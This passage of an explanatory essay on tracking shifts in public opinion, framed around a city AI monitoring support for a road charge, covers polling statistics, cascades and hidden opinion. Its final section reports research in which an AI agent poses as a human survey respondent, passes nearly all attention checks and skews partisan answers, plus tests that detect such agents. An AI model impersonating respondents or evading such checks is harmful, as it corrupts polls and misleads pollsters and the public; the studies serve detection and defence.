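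However, Jackman had to fix the final level of support at the election result to separate opinion from house effects. Without a known result, a poll of 47 per cent fits true support of 47 with an unbiased firm just as well as true support of 50 with a firm that leans three points against the charge. The firms understated Coalition support by 2.8 points on average, though Jackman had assumed before the election that their errors would average out to zero. The city's AI has no known result to use, so the model can help it track changes in support but not determine the level, and only while its polling firm's lean stays constant.

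The hidden-level model has also changed estimates of how inaccurate polls are. A poll taken two weeks before an election may differ from the result because it was wrong or because voters changed their minds afterwards. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) allows for changes in voters' preferences between the poll and the vote, using American presidential polls from 2004 to 2020 and Senate polls from 1992 to 2020. It concludes that earlier estimates of bias were too extreme by 10 per cent for presidential elections and 25 per cent for Senate elections, and that estimates of excess variability were also too large. An AI that attributed every such gap to polling error would give new polls somewhat too little weight.

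### The price of smoothing

A single poll of ordinary size cannot reliably detect a small shift. Jackman calculates that a researcher who wants a 95 per cent chance of detecting a one-point change between two polls needs about 65,000 people in each. Even a four-point change requires about 4,000 in each, so a city that questions 1,000 people a week has to combine evidence from several weeks.

The simplest method is a moving average that gives the newest poll a fixed weight, *λ*:

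new average = *λ* × latest poll + (1 − *λ*) × previous average

This is the updating step of the hidden-level model with *K* held constant. If each poll's sampling error is independent, the average has *λ* / (2 − *λ*) times the variance of a single poll. After a sudden and lasting jump in opinion, the average has covered a share of 1 − (1 − *λ*)ᵏ of the distance by the time *k* new polls have arrived. Suppose the average stood at 54 per cent before this week's poll:

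| Weight *λ* | Share of one poll's variance that remains | Polls needed to register 90 per cent of a jump | Average after this week's 47 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 per cent | 22 | 53.3 per cent |
| 0.2 | 11 per cent | 11 | 52.6 per cent |
| 0.3 | 18 per cent | 7 | 51.9 per cent |
| 0.5 | 33 per cent | 4 | 50.5 per cent |

With a weight of 0.1, one misleading poll has little effect on the AI's estimate, but the AI would take five months to register most of a real collapse in support. With a weight of 0.5, it would take a month, but its estimate would reflect much more of each week's noise.

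The best weight depends on how fast opinion moves. Under the hidden-level model, a weight of 0.1 suits a city where support typically drifts by about 0.17 points a week, while 0.5 suits a typical weekly drift of about 1.1 points. A low weight can also hide a real but temporary shift. If support fell to 47 per cent for two weeks and then recovered, an average with a weight of 0.1 would never drop below 52.6 per cent, apart from sampling noise.

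### Running totals

A moving average produces an estimate but no rule for when to declare a change. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, supplies such a rule. The analyst adds up how far each poll falls below a benchmark, subtracts a small allowance each time so that ordinary noise does not accumulate, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. If *y* is the latest poll, the benchmark is 54 and the allowance is 1 point, then

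new total = max(0, old total + (54 − *y*) − 1)

An alarm follows when the total passes a limit, say 8. A second total can watch for rises in the same way.

Suppose the next six polls show 52, 51, 52, 51, 52 and 51 per cent. Each is within the margin of error of 54, so a person looking at them one by one might dismiss them all. But the total rises to 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and then 9, which triggers the alarm in the sixth week. This week's poll of 47 per cent alone would take the total from zero to 6, which is not enough for an alarm. A poll of 50 per cent next week would then raise the total to 9 and trigger one, while a poll of 54 would lower it to 5.

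With support steady at 54 per cent and no noise except sampling error, this rule would raise a false alarm about once every 65 years. If weighting made the standard error 30 per cent larger, as it does for some leading polls, the rule would raise one every five or six years. The analyst therefore needs an accurate estimate of the noise to set the allowance and the limit.

In *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes*, Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025) describe two monitoring traditions that have developed rather separately. In statistical process control, which includes the rule above, analysts try to detect changes quickly while keeping false alarms infrequent. In sequential testing, they limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5 per cent, however long monitoring lasts. The CUSUM tests used in sequential testing usually compare the average of a benchmark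 period with the average of all later observations. They react slowly to a late change because the later average still includes many observations from before the change. Statisticians have developed variants that reduce this problem.

### How much change matters

All these alarms rest on the idea that opinion normally stands still. Gelman, Robert and Rousseau (2018) reject that idea in *Inherent Difficulties of Non-Bayesian Likelihood-based Inference*, a review of a statistics textbook. The textbook's question is whether support for a president changed between surveys taken before and after a speech. The reviewers reply that "support for any political position is always changing", so the useful question is how much it changed, or among whom. Asking whether it changed would make sense if opinion stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, but George W. Bush's approval ratings, their example,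 moved continuously over both short and long periods.

This is consistent with Page and Shapiro, because answers to the questions they counted as stable could still have moved by several points. Gelman and colleagues still think it reasonable to use a significance test to ask whether the data are consistent with no change, as long as nobody mistakes this for the question that matters.

The objection becomes more serious as the data grows. With two samples of 2 million independent responses each, a difference of 0.1 points would be statistically significant. An AI that monitored millions of clicks with an ordinary test would detect changes almost constantly, and few would be large enough to affect any decision.

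Bastian and colleagues respond by testing for a relevant change, meaning one larger than a threshold, Δ, that the analyst fixes in advance. If *μ*₁ is average support in the benchmark period and *μ*ₙ is support at a later time *n*, the hypothesis under test is

|*μ*ₙ − *μ*₁| ≤ Δ at every time *n*

Opinion may move as often as it likes within this band. The test raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that opinion has left it. The procedure works as follows:

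1. Calculate the average of a benchmark period in which opinion was stable.
2. After each new poll, compare the most recent polls with an equal number just before them, and repeat this for every possible number of polls. If the largest weighted difference passes a limit, record a change and stop using the polls from before it.
3. Average the polls since the last recorded change, measure the distance from the benchmark and subtract Δ.
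4. Multiply the result by a factor that gives more weight to a longer run of polls since the change, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a critical value.

The critical value is hard to set because the right choice depends on future changes in opinion. The procedure starts by assuming the least favourable future and lowers the critical value as more changes appear. In most simulations, the false alarm rate stayed at or below the intended 5 per cent. The test detected changes well above the threshold in at least 80 per cent of runs, but in the hardest setting it detected only about a third of those just above it.

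In the road-charge example, suppose the city will drop the charge if support falls below half. The benchmark is 54 per cent, so the threshold is a fall of 4 points. This week's poll is 7 points below last week's. Using those two polls alone, that difference is 3.1 standard errors from no change, but only 1.3 from a fall of 4 points. This is strong evidence that the figure has moved by more than chance would explain, but much weaker evidence that it has moved far enough to affect the decision.

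### Two German parties

Bastian and colleagues also ran their procedure on 625 German polls from April 2020 to January 2023, using the first 62 as the benchmark. For comparison, they applied four standard tests of no change. These tests raised alarms about support for the Greens after 1, 30, 33 and 35 polls, and about support for the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) after 15 to 24 polls. All four tests had stopped by early October 2020, so they missed the much larger swings of the following year. An analyst could restart a standard test after each alarm, but another small change would probably soon stop it again.

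The researchers kept the new procedure running and tracked the largest threshold that the evidence showed opinion had crossed, rather than choosing one threshold. For the Christian Democrats, this was about 0.75 points until March 2021, when it jumped to 2 points. It later rose to almost 4. In the summer, a camera caught their candidate for chancellor, Armin Laschet, laughing during a speech in a region that floods had just devastated. On 26 August, the procedure detected a change in the party's support, which it dated to 1 August.

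Across the two parties, detection came about two to fifteen weeks after the estimated date of a change. But German polls appeared every day or two. If the city's AI needed as many polls to detect a change, it would take two months to more than a year with its weekly survey.

The German study has no independent record of when opinion changed, so the researchers cannot measure how accurate their dates are. They treat differences between polls as independent noise, although the polls come from several institutes, each of which may have its own lean. The choice of threshold is also a matter of judgement. When the researchers applied the method to the blood sugar of a man with diabetes, they could base the threshold on medical definitions of dangerous levels, but no such standard exists for public opinion.

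### Adding online traces

If weekly polls are too slow, the AI could combine them with data that arrive every day. *Correcting public opinion trends through Bayesian data assimilation* (Hendrickx, Arcucci and colleagues, 2021) does this for the 2016 referendum on whether Britain should leave the European Union. It combines 97 polls from the last four months of the campaign with tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by software. Of 23 million tweets, the software had assigned 182,553 to Leave and 310,932 to Remain with enough confidence to count them.

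Daily support on Twitter and in the polls was at first almost uncorrelated (−0.03). The researchers then smoothed the Twitter data and shifted them by up to 23 days to find the best match with the polls. Three of their four methods gave a gap of 16 days and the other gave 15. They assumed that polls lag true opinion by 2 days because of the time interviews take, and concluded that Twitter runs 14 days ahead of true opinion.

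They then combined the two shifted series using the same updating step as in the hidden-level model, with the Twitter figure as the old estimate and the poll as the new evidence. They tried values of *K* from 0.43 to 0.95. At 0.95, the combined estimate closely followed the polls, which showed support for Leave declining in the final days. At 0.75 and below, the estimate showed Leave rising strongly. Leave won with 51.9 per cent of the vote.

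The researchers take this as a sign that the combined estimate is better than either source alone, but the evidence is thin. Even after the shift, the correlation was at most 0.25. They chose the lag because it gave the best fit, and they acknowledge that smoothing can create misleading correlations. The 14-day lead depends on their assumption about the polls. The method requires errors that average zero, but the gaps between the two sources leaned towards Remain. Above all, the data could not determine the right value of *K*, and the only check was a single result that everyone already knew. Before the vote, nobody could have known whether to believe the version that showed Leave rising or the one that showed it falling.

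The city's AI would face the same problem with complaints and clicks. A sudden rise in complaints might be a good reason to order an extra poll. But to include complaints in its estimate of support, the AI would need to know how long before opinion they tend to change, and how closely the two are related. It could learn this only from many past cases in which someone had measured opinion well.

### Why the figure moved

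Even a perfect test would show only that a figure had moved, roughly when, and by how much. If opponents of the road charge became more willing to answer surveys and stayed that way for months, the moving average, the CUSUM and the test for relevant change would all eventually show a fall in support, even if nobody had changed their mind. Longer monitoring helps to rule out chance and brief disturbances, but it cannot show whether a lasting shift comes from changed opinions or from a change in who answers.

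The date of a shift in the German polls reveals little about its cause. Bastian and colleagues date one fall in Christian Democratic support to 15 February 2021. The authorities had decided to extend the Covid-19 lockdown five days before that date, and corruption allegations against a politician from the party became public ten days after it. Because the estimated date is imprecise, either event could have contributed. So could something that nobody thought to look for. The researchers note only that these events happened at about the same time as the fall. They do attribute a downward trend in the polls to the footage of Laschet laughing, but their procedure does not test that claim.

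A panel narrows the possibilities by showing that the same people now give different answers, but it does not show why. Keswani and colleagues had at least 180 choices from each participant and could not tell reflection from fatigue, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons. The city could ask residents who have turned against the charge for theirs. Their reasons would help to separate anger about the missing bus lanes from confusion over a reworded question, though a resident may not know how much her view is influenced by what she thinks her neighbours believe.

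## Cascades, media attention and hidden opinion

A resident who knows little about the road charge can learn from what her neighbours say about it. But if she only repeats their view, anyone who listens to her learns nothing new. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that a whole population can come to agree in this way even if everyone reasons well and nobody cares about fitting in. In an informational cascade, as they define it, a person does best to follow those before her, whatever her own information suggests.

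### How two answers can settle the rest

Suppose residents at a public meeting take turns saying whether the charge has reduced traffic. Before the meeting, yes and no are equally likely to be true. Each resident has a private hint, such as her own recent journeys, that is right 70 per cent of the time. Everyone wants to answer correctly and hears the earlier answers, but not the hints behind them.

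1. The first resident's hint suggests that traffic has not fallen. She has nothing else to go on, so she says no.
2. The second resident can infer her hint from her answer. If his own hint agrees, he says no. If it points the other way, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says no.
3. The third resident has heard two noes, though the second may have come from a coin toss. She puts the chance that traffic has not fallen at 75 per cent. If her own hint suggests that it has fallen, the chance drops to 57 per cent. No is still the better answer, so she says no whatever her hint.
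4. The fourth resident knows that the third would have said no in any case, so her answer tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also says no, as does everyone after him.

The figures in the third step come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The probability of hearing two noes is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595 if traffic has not fallen

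0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195 if traffic has fallen

Dividing 0.595 by the sum of the two figures gives 0.75. A contrary hint multiplies 0.595 by 0.3 and the other figure by 0.7, which lowers the result to 0.57.

A hundred residents may end up saying no, but their answers together will be no better evidence that traffic has not fallen than the first two were. The other 98 residents could all have hints that it has fallen without anyone finding out.

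If *p* is the accuracy of each hint, the probability that a cascade settles on the right answer is

*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

When *p* is 0.7, a cascade is right about 75 per cent of the time. A resident who ignored everyone else would be right 70 per cent of the time, so listening to the whole meeting adds only about five percentage points. If just eleven residents had written down their hints before anyone spoke, the majority would have been right about 92 per cent of the time.

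Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, it also breaks easily. Suppose the city publishes a traffic count that is as reliable as one resident's hint, and it suggests that traffic has fallen. The next resident whose hint agrees with the count will say yes, even after a hundred noes. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that, when hints are 75 per cent accurate, 81 per cent of cascades are correct by the thousandth person without public releases like this. An average of one release per thousand people raises that to 86 per cent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 per cent.

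A crowd can also reverse simply because people know the right answer may have changed. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which there is a 5 per cent chance that the right answer has changed after the hundredth person. Knowing this, people start using their own information again. The chance that the crowd reverses is over 9 per cent, so mass behaviour can change more often than the right answer does.

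Real people seem to join cascades less readily than the model implies. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 laboratory experiments of this kind and found that the average participant went against her own information only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one. The third resident's odds are about 1.3 to one, so many people in her place would trust their own hint. Real cascades therefore probably start later and contain more information than those in the model. No cascade would form if each resident stated her exact confidence instead of yes or no, because later speakers could work out her hint.

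Residents may have copied one another's opinions in the week before a poll, even though the polling firm questions them separately. The poll's 1,000 answers are still good evidence of how many residents support the charge, but they are much weaker evidence that the charge has failed, because hundreds of the opponents may have relied on the same two neighbours.

### Repetition and reputation

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that this shortcut can produce an "availability cascade", in which talk about a danger makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to talk about it.

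A cascade has an informational part, in which people who know little about an issue learn from what others appear to believe, and a reputational part, in which people endorse the prevailing view to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. Activists, companies or officials may try to start a cascade by drawing attention to striking cases.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a canal where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978, after alarming reports in the local press, a resident named Lois Gibbs went from door to door organising protests. The local health department published figures showing no excess of leukaemia but did not explain them, and frightened residents could not understand them. That August the state declared a health emergency and agreed to move 239 families. People who questioned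 the alarming studies that followed risked accusations of helping a cover-up. By 1980, 80 per cent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites, and Congress approved $1.6 billion to clean them up.

In a 1999 article that argues for shielding regulators from public pressure, Kuran and Sunstein concluded that the health evidence did not prove the waste had ever put anyone at significant risk. They also accepted that such campaigns often do good by forcing debate on long-ignored problems. An AI therefore could not tell from a cascade alone whether the underlying complaint was justified.

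This cascade was also much less fragile than the one at the public meeting. A panel of experts appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this had no noticeable effect on events, and in 1987 Americans still ranked hazardous waste first among environmental problems. New information can break a cascade that rests only on information, but it may do little while people would face disapproval for mentioning it.

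### Opinions that people hide

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, made the reputational half the basis of a theory of revolutions. He distinguishes a person's private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, from the public preference she states openly. Preference falsification is stating a public preference that differs from the private one. In his model, a person with private preference *x* chooses the public position *y* that gives her the largest total of

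reputation(*y*) + integrity(*y*, given *x*)

The reputational benefit of a position grows with the number of people who already hold it publicly. The integrity term shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*, because people dislike pretending. The model leaves out any hope of changing the outcome, since one person's stand has almost no effect on it.

Each person therefore has a tipping point, at which enough others have spoken out to make honesty worthwhile. Granovetter (1978), who studied riots, called it a threshold, the share of a group that a person must see join before she does. Someone with a threshold of zero will act even if no one else has.

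Suppose ten residents all privately dislike the road charge, in a neighbourhood where opponents of it are unpopular. Each will criticise it openly once a certain number of others have done so:

| Resident | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold last week | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold this week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

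Last week A criticised the charge, but nobody else would join in. Then B had to pay the charge on a trip to hospital, which annoyed her enough to lower her threshold from 2 to 1. Now A's criticism is enough for B, two critics are enough for C, three are enough for D, and so on up to J. Open opposition goes from one resident in ten to all ten. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, and all ten disliked the charge in both weeks.

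An observer who misjudged B's threshold by one would have predicted the wrong outcome. Kuran says this is why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, leading the opposition from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive.

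Afterwards everyone can explain what happened, because people reveal grievances they had kept quiet about. Residents C to J in the city could likewise all give sincere reasons for opposing the charge, but those reasons are old and do not explain why they spoke out this week.

Publicly expressed opinion can also shift further than private opinion. As the Shah's defeat became more likely, many of his supporters switched to Khomeini, and those who had preferred the Shah most strongly held out longest. If J had privately liked the charge, he might still have joined the other nine to avoid standing alone. There would then have been eight people hiding their opposition during the silence and one hiding his support during the revolt.

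### Misjudging what others think

People may stay silent because they misjudge what others think. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold one view but believe that most of the others reject it. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found this among 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In private, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many of the others agreed.

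The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service, and 32 per cent of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Several months later, the wives of the informed men were more likely to have applied for jobs outside the home and to have had interviews. The difference in how many had found such work was too small to distinguish from chance.

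The men learned what others thought of women's work, but nothing about its merits. An AI that tracked behaviour alone would have recorded a shift towards women's employment, although support for it already existed.

### Songs, votes and news stories

Researchers have also created small markets and discussions in which they control what people see of others' choices. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without seeing others' downloads. The rest each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song.

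All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads but produced different hits. One song ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Popularity was therefore a poor measure of what participants would have chosen on their own. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, though the very best songs eventually recovered.

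A single vote can start this process. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, worked with a website where users vote on one another's comments. Over five months they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments one extra vote up or down. The first reader of a comment with an extra up-vote was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up than the first reader of an untouched comment, and its final rating was 25 per cent higher on average. An extra down-vote had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected it by voting the comment up. The herding appeared in discussions of politics and business but not of economics or general news.

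Lee and Kim (2018), in *Public opinion by a poll process*, model what happens when a poll displays its running score. If *n* of the first *t* voters have chosen an option that a share *f* of the population prefers, the probability that the next vote goes to that option is

(*n* + *k* × *f*) / (*t* + *k*)

Here *k* measures how much confidence voters have in their own preference. If *k* is 50, a voter gives her own view as much weight as 50 earlier votes. Suppose *k* is 50 and 54 per cent of residents support the road charge. Across many polls the final score averages 54 per cent, but in a single poll it is typically off by about 7 points, however many people vote. The charge loses in more than a quarter of these polls. If the first five votes are all against it, whether they come from angry residents or fake accounts, the charge is more likely to lose than to win.

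The formula exaggerates the danger in long polls, because it implies that the thousandth voter gives her own view only about 5 per cent of the weight. Lee and Kim did not test it on real voters, but it shows why a large number of votes cannot correct a poll in which each voter sees the earlier votes. The music experiment suggests the same.

News coverage affects how much people say about a subject and, to a smaller degree, which side they take. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to take part in an experiment. A few outlets at a time agreed to publish articles on the same broad subject, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose one of them for the articles to appear. They repeated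 this 35 times.

Over the week after publication, social media posts on the subject increased by about 63 per cent of a normal day's total, or roughly 9 per cent of a normal week's. The balance of opinion in the posts moved about 2 percentage points towards the view in the articles. Three small outlets could produce these changes without any event taking place. An AI that counted posts would have recorded a rise in interest, most of it from people who had simply begun to talk about the subject.

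### Whether published polls sway opinion

The city's weekly poll figure might influence residents once the city publishes it. *The Bandwagon Effect in an Online Voting Experiment With Real Political Organizations* (Farjam, 2021) found that options with a majority in the polls gained about 7 per cent more votes when participants could see those polls.

Evidence from real elections is harder to obtain, because popular candidates do well in both polls and the vote, whether or not the polls influence voters. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015) avoid this problem in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* by studying a change in French voting times. Some overseas territories voted after exit polls from mainland France had revealed the likely winner, until a reform moved their vote earlier. The researchers estimate that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and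 made those who voted more likely to choose the expected winner. Early results can have a similar effect within a campaign. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of John Kerry, whose victories in the first Democratic primaries of 2004 won him support in later ones.

All these people either knew little about the options or knew that their vote could hardly matter. A resident who pays the road charge every morning has better information, and a poll would probably influence her less. Even so, if the city announces that support has fallen to 47 per cent, next week's figure may partly reflect the announcement. But publishing the figure can also bring out hidden opinion. Supporters who thought they were a small minority might learn that nearly half the city agrees with them and become more willing to speak.

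### Surges that faded and changes that lasted

After a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020, protests spread across the United States. In June, Pew Research Center found that 67 per cent of American adults supported the Black Lives Matter movement. Support fell to 55 per cent by September and was 51 per cent in 2023. Pew draws these samples from a standing panel, so a sudden change in who answered is less likely to explain the swing than it would be in an ordinary poll. But the totals can't show whether people were sincerely moved by the killing and later lost interest or changed their minds, or whether they said in June what they felt was expected of them.

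Support for same-sex marriage changed much more slowly. Gallup, a polling company, recorded 27 per cent of Americans in favour in 1996, 53 per cent in 2011 and 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023, a rise of less than two points a year. By 2025 support had slipped to 68 per cent because many Republicans had turned against it, but most of the increase had lasted for years. Baunach (2012), in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010*, attributes most of the earlier rise to people changing their minds rather than to younger generations replacing older ones.

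The speed of a change is therefore an unreliable clue to whether it will last. Concern about hazardous waste rose within two years of the first stories about Love Canal and was still present a decade later. In June 2020 an AI could have detected the sharp rise in support for Black Lives Matter, but it could not have predicted how much of the rise would remain by September.

A cascade can change what residents think or only what they say. Even if they sincerely believe the road charge has failed because their neighbours say so, that belief may rest on two people's journeys to work, and one good traffic count might reverse it. If they opposed the charge all along and only now dare to say so, the AI has discovered an old preference and would be wrong to wait for the mood to pass. Any of these could produce a fall in support from 54 to 47 per cent.

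### Tests for hidden and borrowed opinions

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without asking any of them to admit to it. The polling firm would randomly split its respondents into two halves. Respondents in the first half would see three proposals, such as a new swimming pool, later library hours and free parking on Sundays, and report only how many they support. Those in the second half would see the same three plus the road charge. If the averages are 1.60 and 2.07, the difference implies that 47 per cent support the charge, though nobody can tell which residents they are.

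This privacy greatly reduces precision. If the answers in each half have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error with 1,000 respondents is 6.3 points, four times that of a direct question. The city would need about 16,000 respondents to match the precision of its ordinary poll. A list experiment with 1,000 respondents can therefore detect a third of residents hiding their views, but it is too imprecise to show whether hidden views explain a seven-point drop.

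*Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used this method in Russia in early 2015. Its list experiments put support for President Vladimir Putin at about 80 per cent, within 10 points of the answers to direct questions, so fear of answering honestly could explain only a small part of his rating. In the United States, *Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?* (Lax, Phillips and Stollwerk, 2016) found no sign that people were overstating their support. Both results are reasons not to assume that a surprising majority must be insincere.

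A secret ballot is simpler and works for any number of people. Residents answer on paper or online, without an interviewer or family member watching. If the result differs from a telephone poll taken the same week, some residents may be changing their answers to suit whoever is listening. The firm should assign people to the two methods at random, since those who choose to answer online may hold different views. It should also hide the running tally until the vote closes.

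Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, asked people how their friends, family and acquaintances would vote. The answers predicted the results of the 2016 American and 2017 French elections better than people's own voting intentions did. Such questions help because people can report an unpopular view among their friends without admitting they hold it themselves, and because their answers also cover people the pollster never reached.

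The firm can also ask residents to guess what percentage of people in the city support the charge. If 54 per cent support it in private but the average guess is 35 per cent, many supporters are probably keeping quiet, and a small event could lead them to speak up. As the Saudi men showed, people can be badly wrong about strangers, so the guesses measure what residents believe about one another, not actual support.

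None of these methods detects an informational cascade, because people caught up in one sincerely believe what they say. To detect one, the firm can ask opponents what they know about the charge first-hand and where they heard the rest. If most cite the same radio interview, the AI should expect their opposition to weaken if that interview proves wrong. Deliberation can test whether people would keep their view after learning more and discussing it.

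Repeated measurement is the only direct test of whether a change lasts. The firm can survey the same residents again after two weeks, and once more after two or three months. Support for Black Lives Matter fell 12 percentage points between June and September 2020, so a single repeat in the following week might have missed most of the decline. Each round should include a secret ballot, since people can keep expressing an opinion in public after they stop holding it in private. All of these tests also depend on the answers coming from residents of the city, not from software that imitates them.

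## Answers that no member of the public gave

An online poll can contain answers from software posing as people, or from people who choose answers at random to collect a reward. Someone can also publish figures for a poll that never took place, and some companies openly ask a language model what the public would say. The AI then receives figures that look like public opinion but are based on opinions that no member of the public expressed.

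The effect of fake answers on a poll depends on how many there are and how one-sided they are. If *q* is the share of answers that are fake, *s* is support among real respondents and *f* is support among fake ones, then

measured support = (1 − *q*) × *s* + *q* × *f*

Suppose real support for the road charge is still 54 per cent and every fake answer opposes it. Measured support falls to 47 per cent when *q* is 13 per cent, or 130 of the 1,000 answers. About 75 fake answers are enough to bring measured support below 50 per cent.

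The fake answers may have nothing to do with the charge. Some people who take surveys for money say yes to every question. If real support had been 47 per cent for months, but 13 per cent of the answers came from these people, the poll would have shown 54 per cent all along. In the week the firm found a way to remove them, the figure would drop to 47, and the AI would see a collapse in support when the poll had only become more accurate.

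### An agent that passes for a person

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI agent that fills in online surveys while posing as a human. The agent ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Westwood gave it 20 attention checks, the simple questions that pollsters use to catch careless respondents and crude bots, and repeated each one 300 times. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent.

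Westwood also told the agent to favour one party or the other. When he asked about the 2028 presidential election, the Republican share of its answers rose from 38 to 97 per cent under a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1 per cent under a pro-Democratic one. The invented respondents' stated party affiliations hardly changed, so weighting by party, which removed much of the phantom swing in 2012, would do little to correct for such answers.

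He then calculated how many of these answers it would have taken to change the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 would have put the trailing candidate ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put that candidate ahead by more than the margin of error.

The first range is so low because the leads were tiny. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate overturn it. Sampling error could also overturn such a lead, and a careful reader would have called the poll a tie. An AI that acts whenever a majority changes sides is much easier to fool than one that waits for a large change.

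Westwood didn't put fake answers into a real poll. He points out that an attacker would have to create accounts and then be selected for the survey, and that polls that recruit people by random telephone dialling or by address are probably immune. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey from a link is far easier than staying on a managed panel, where the company tracks each account's devices and answers across many surveys. Westwood tested only the easier task, and he has not released his code, so others cannot check his central results.

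*PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected this letter. One of the letter's authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise the company. Their distinction is still fair, but it does not establish how many agents are already answering surveys.

### How common fake answers are

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to estimate how many online survey responses come from AI agents. They put 12 detection tests into a survey and gave it to AI agents, to respondents from seven online platforms and to 211 people who took it in person. The in-person group showed that some tests were hard for humans too, so a high failure rate on those would not be evidence of AI. The researchers kept five tests that commercial AI agents often failed and almost no human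 did.

Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five. The rate was 6.0 per cent on Prolific, between 8.6 and 19.6 per cent on five other platforms, and 41.0 per cent among workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. If the tests catch every agent but also flag 2.4 per cent of humans, then

failure rate = *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.024

This puts the share of agents, *q*, at about 4 per cent on Prolific and 40 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Both figures are rough because the samples contained only 200 and 100 people, Prolific's rate did not clearly differ from the in-person group's, and people at home may fail a test by pasting in text or looking up an answer.

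A study funded by Prolific found fewer fake responses. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it flagged under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In a trial, Prolific's detector had flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outside researchers cannot test the detector. The two studies found different rates of fake responses on Mechanical Turk, but both found a much higher rate there than on the other platforms. A pollster's choice of supplier could therefore matter more than any check it adds afterwards.

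People also commit much of the fraud. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Litman, who found people trading tips on how to get into paid surveys and buying and selling worker accounts. Many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English.

Some genuine participants use a chatbot to help with their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 per cent of participants from Prolific tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. A resident who asks a chatbot to phrase her complaint about the road charge still has a complaint. But if the city's AI reads thousands of such complaints to learn what bothers people, some of the reasons it finds may have come from the chatbot rather than from residents.

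Zhang and colleagues doubt that more sophisticated agents escaped their tests in large numbers. They did obtain one agent, built by an expert who knew the tests in advance, that four of the five tests never detected. The expert didn't try to beat the fifth. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1.

That expense deters people who fake answers for profit, because nobody could make a living that way. It would hardly deter a political campaign to abolish the road charge, since the campaign isn't after the dollar and the 130 answers in the example would cost about $810 at that price. The campaign's main difficulty would be getting its accounts into the sample.

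### Three ways to screen respondents

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three methods of cleaning up an opt-in poll, whose respondents sign themselves up. He used a survey of 11,114 American adults from November 2024, shortly after the presidential election.

- Trap questions ask about things that almost nobody has done. One asked whether respondents had ever visited the International Space Station, and 10 per cent said yes.
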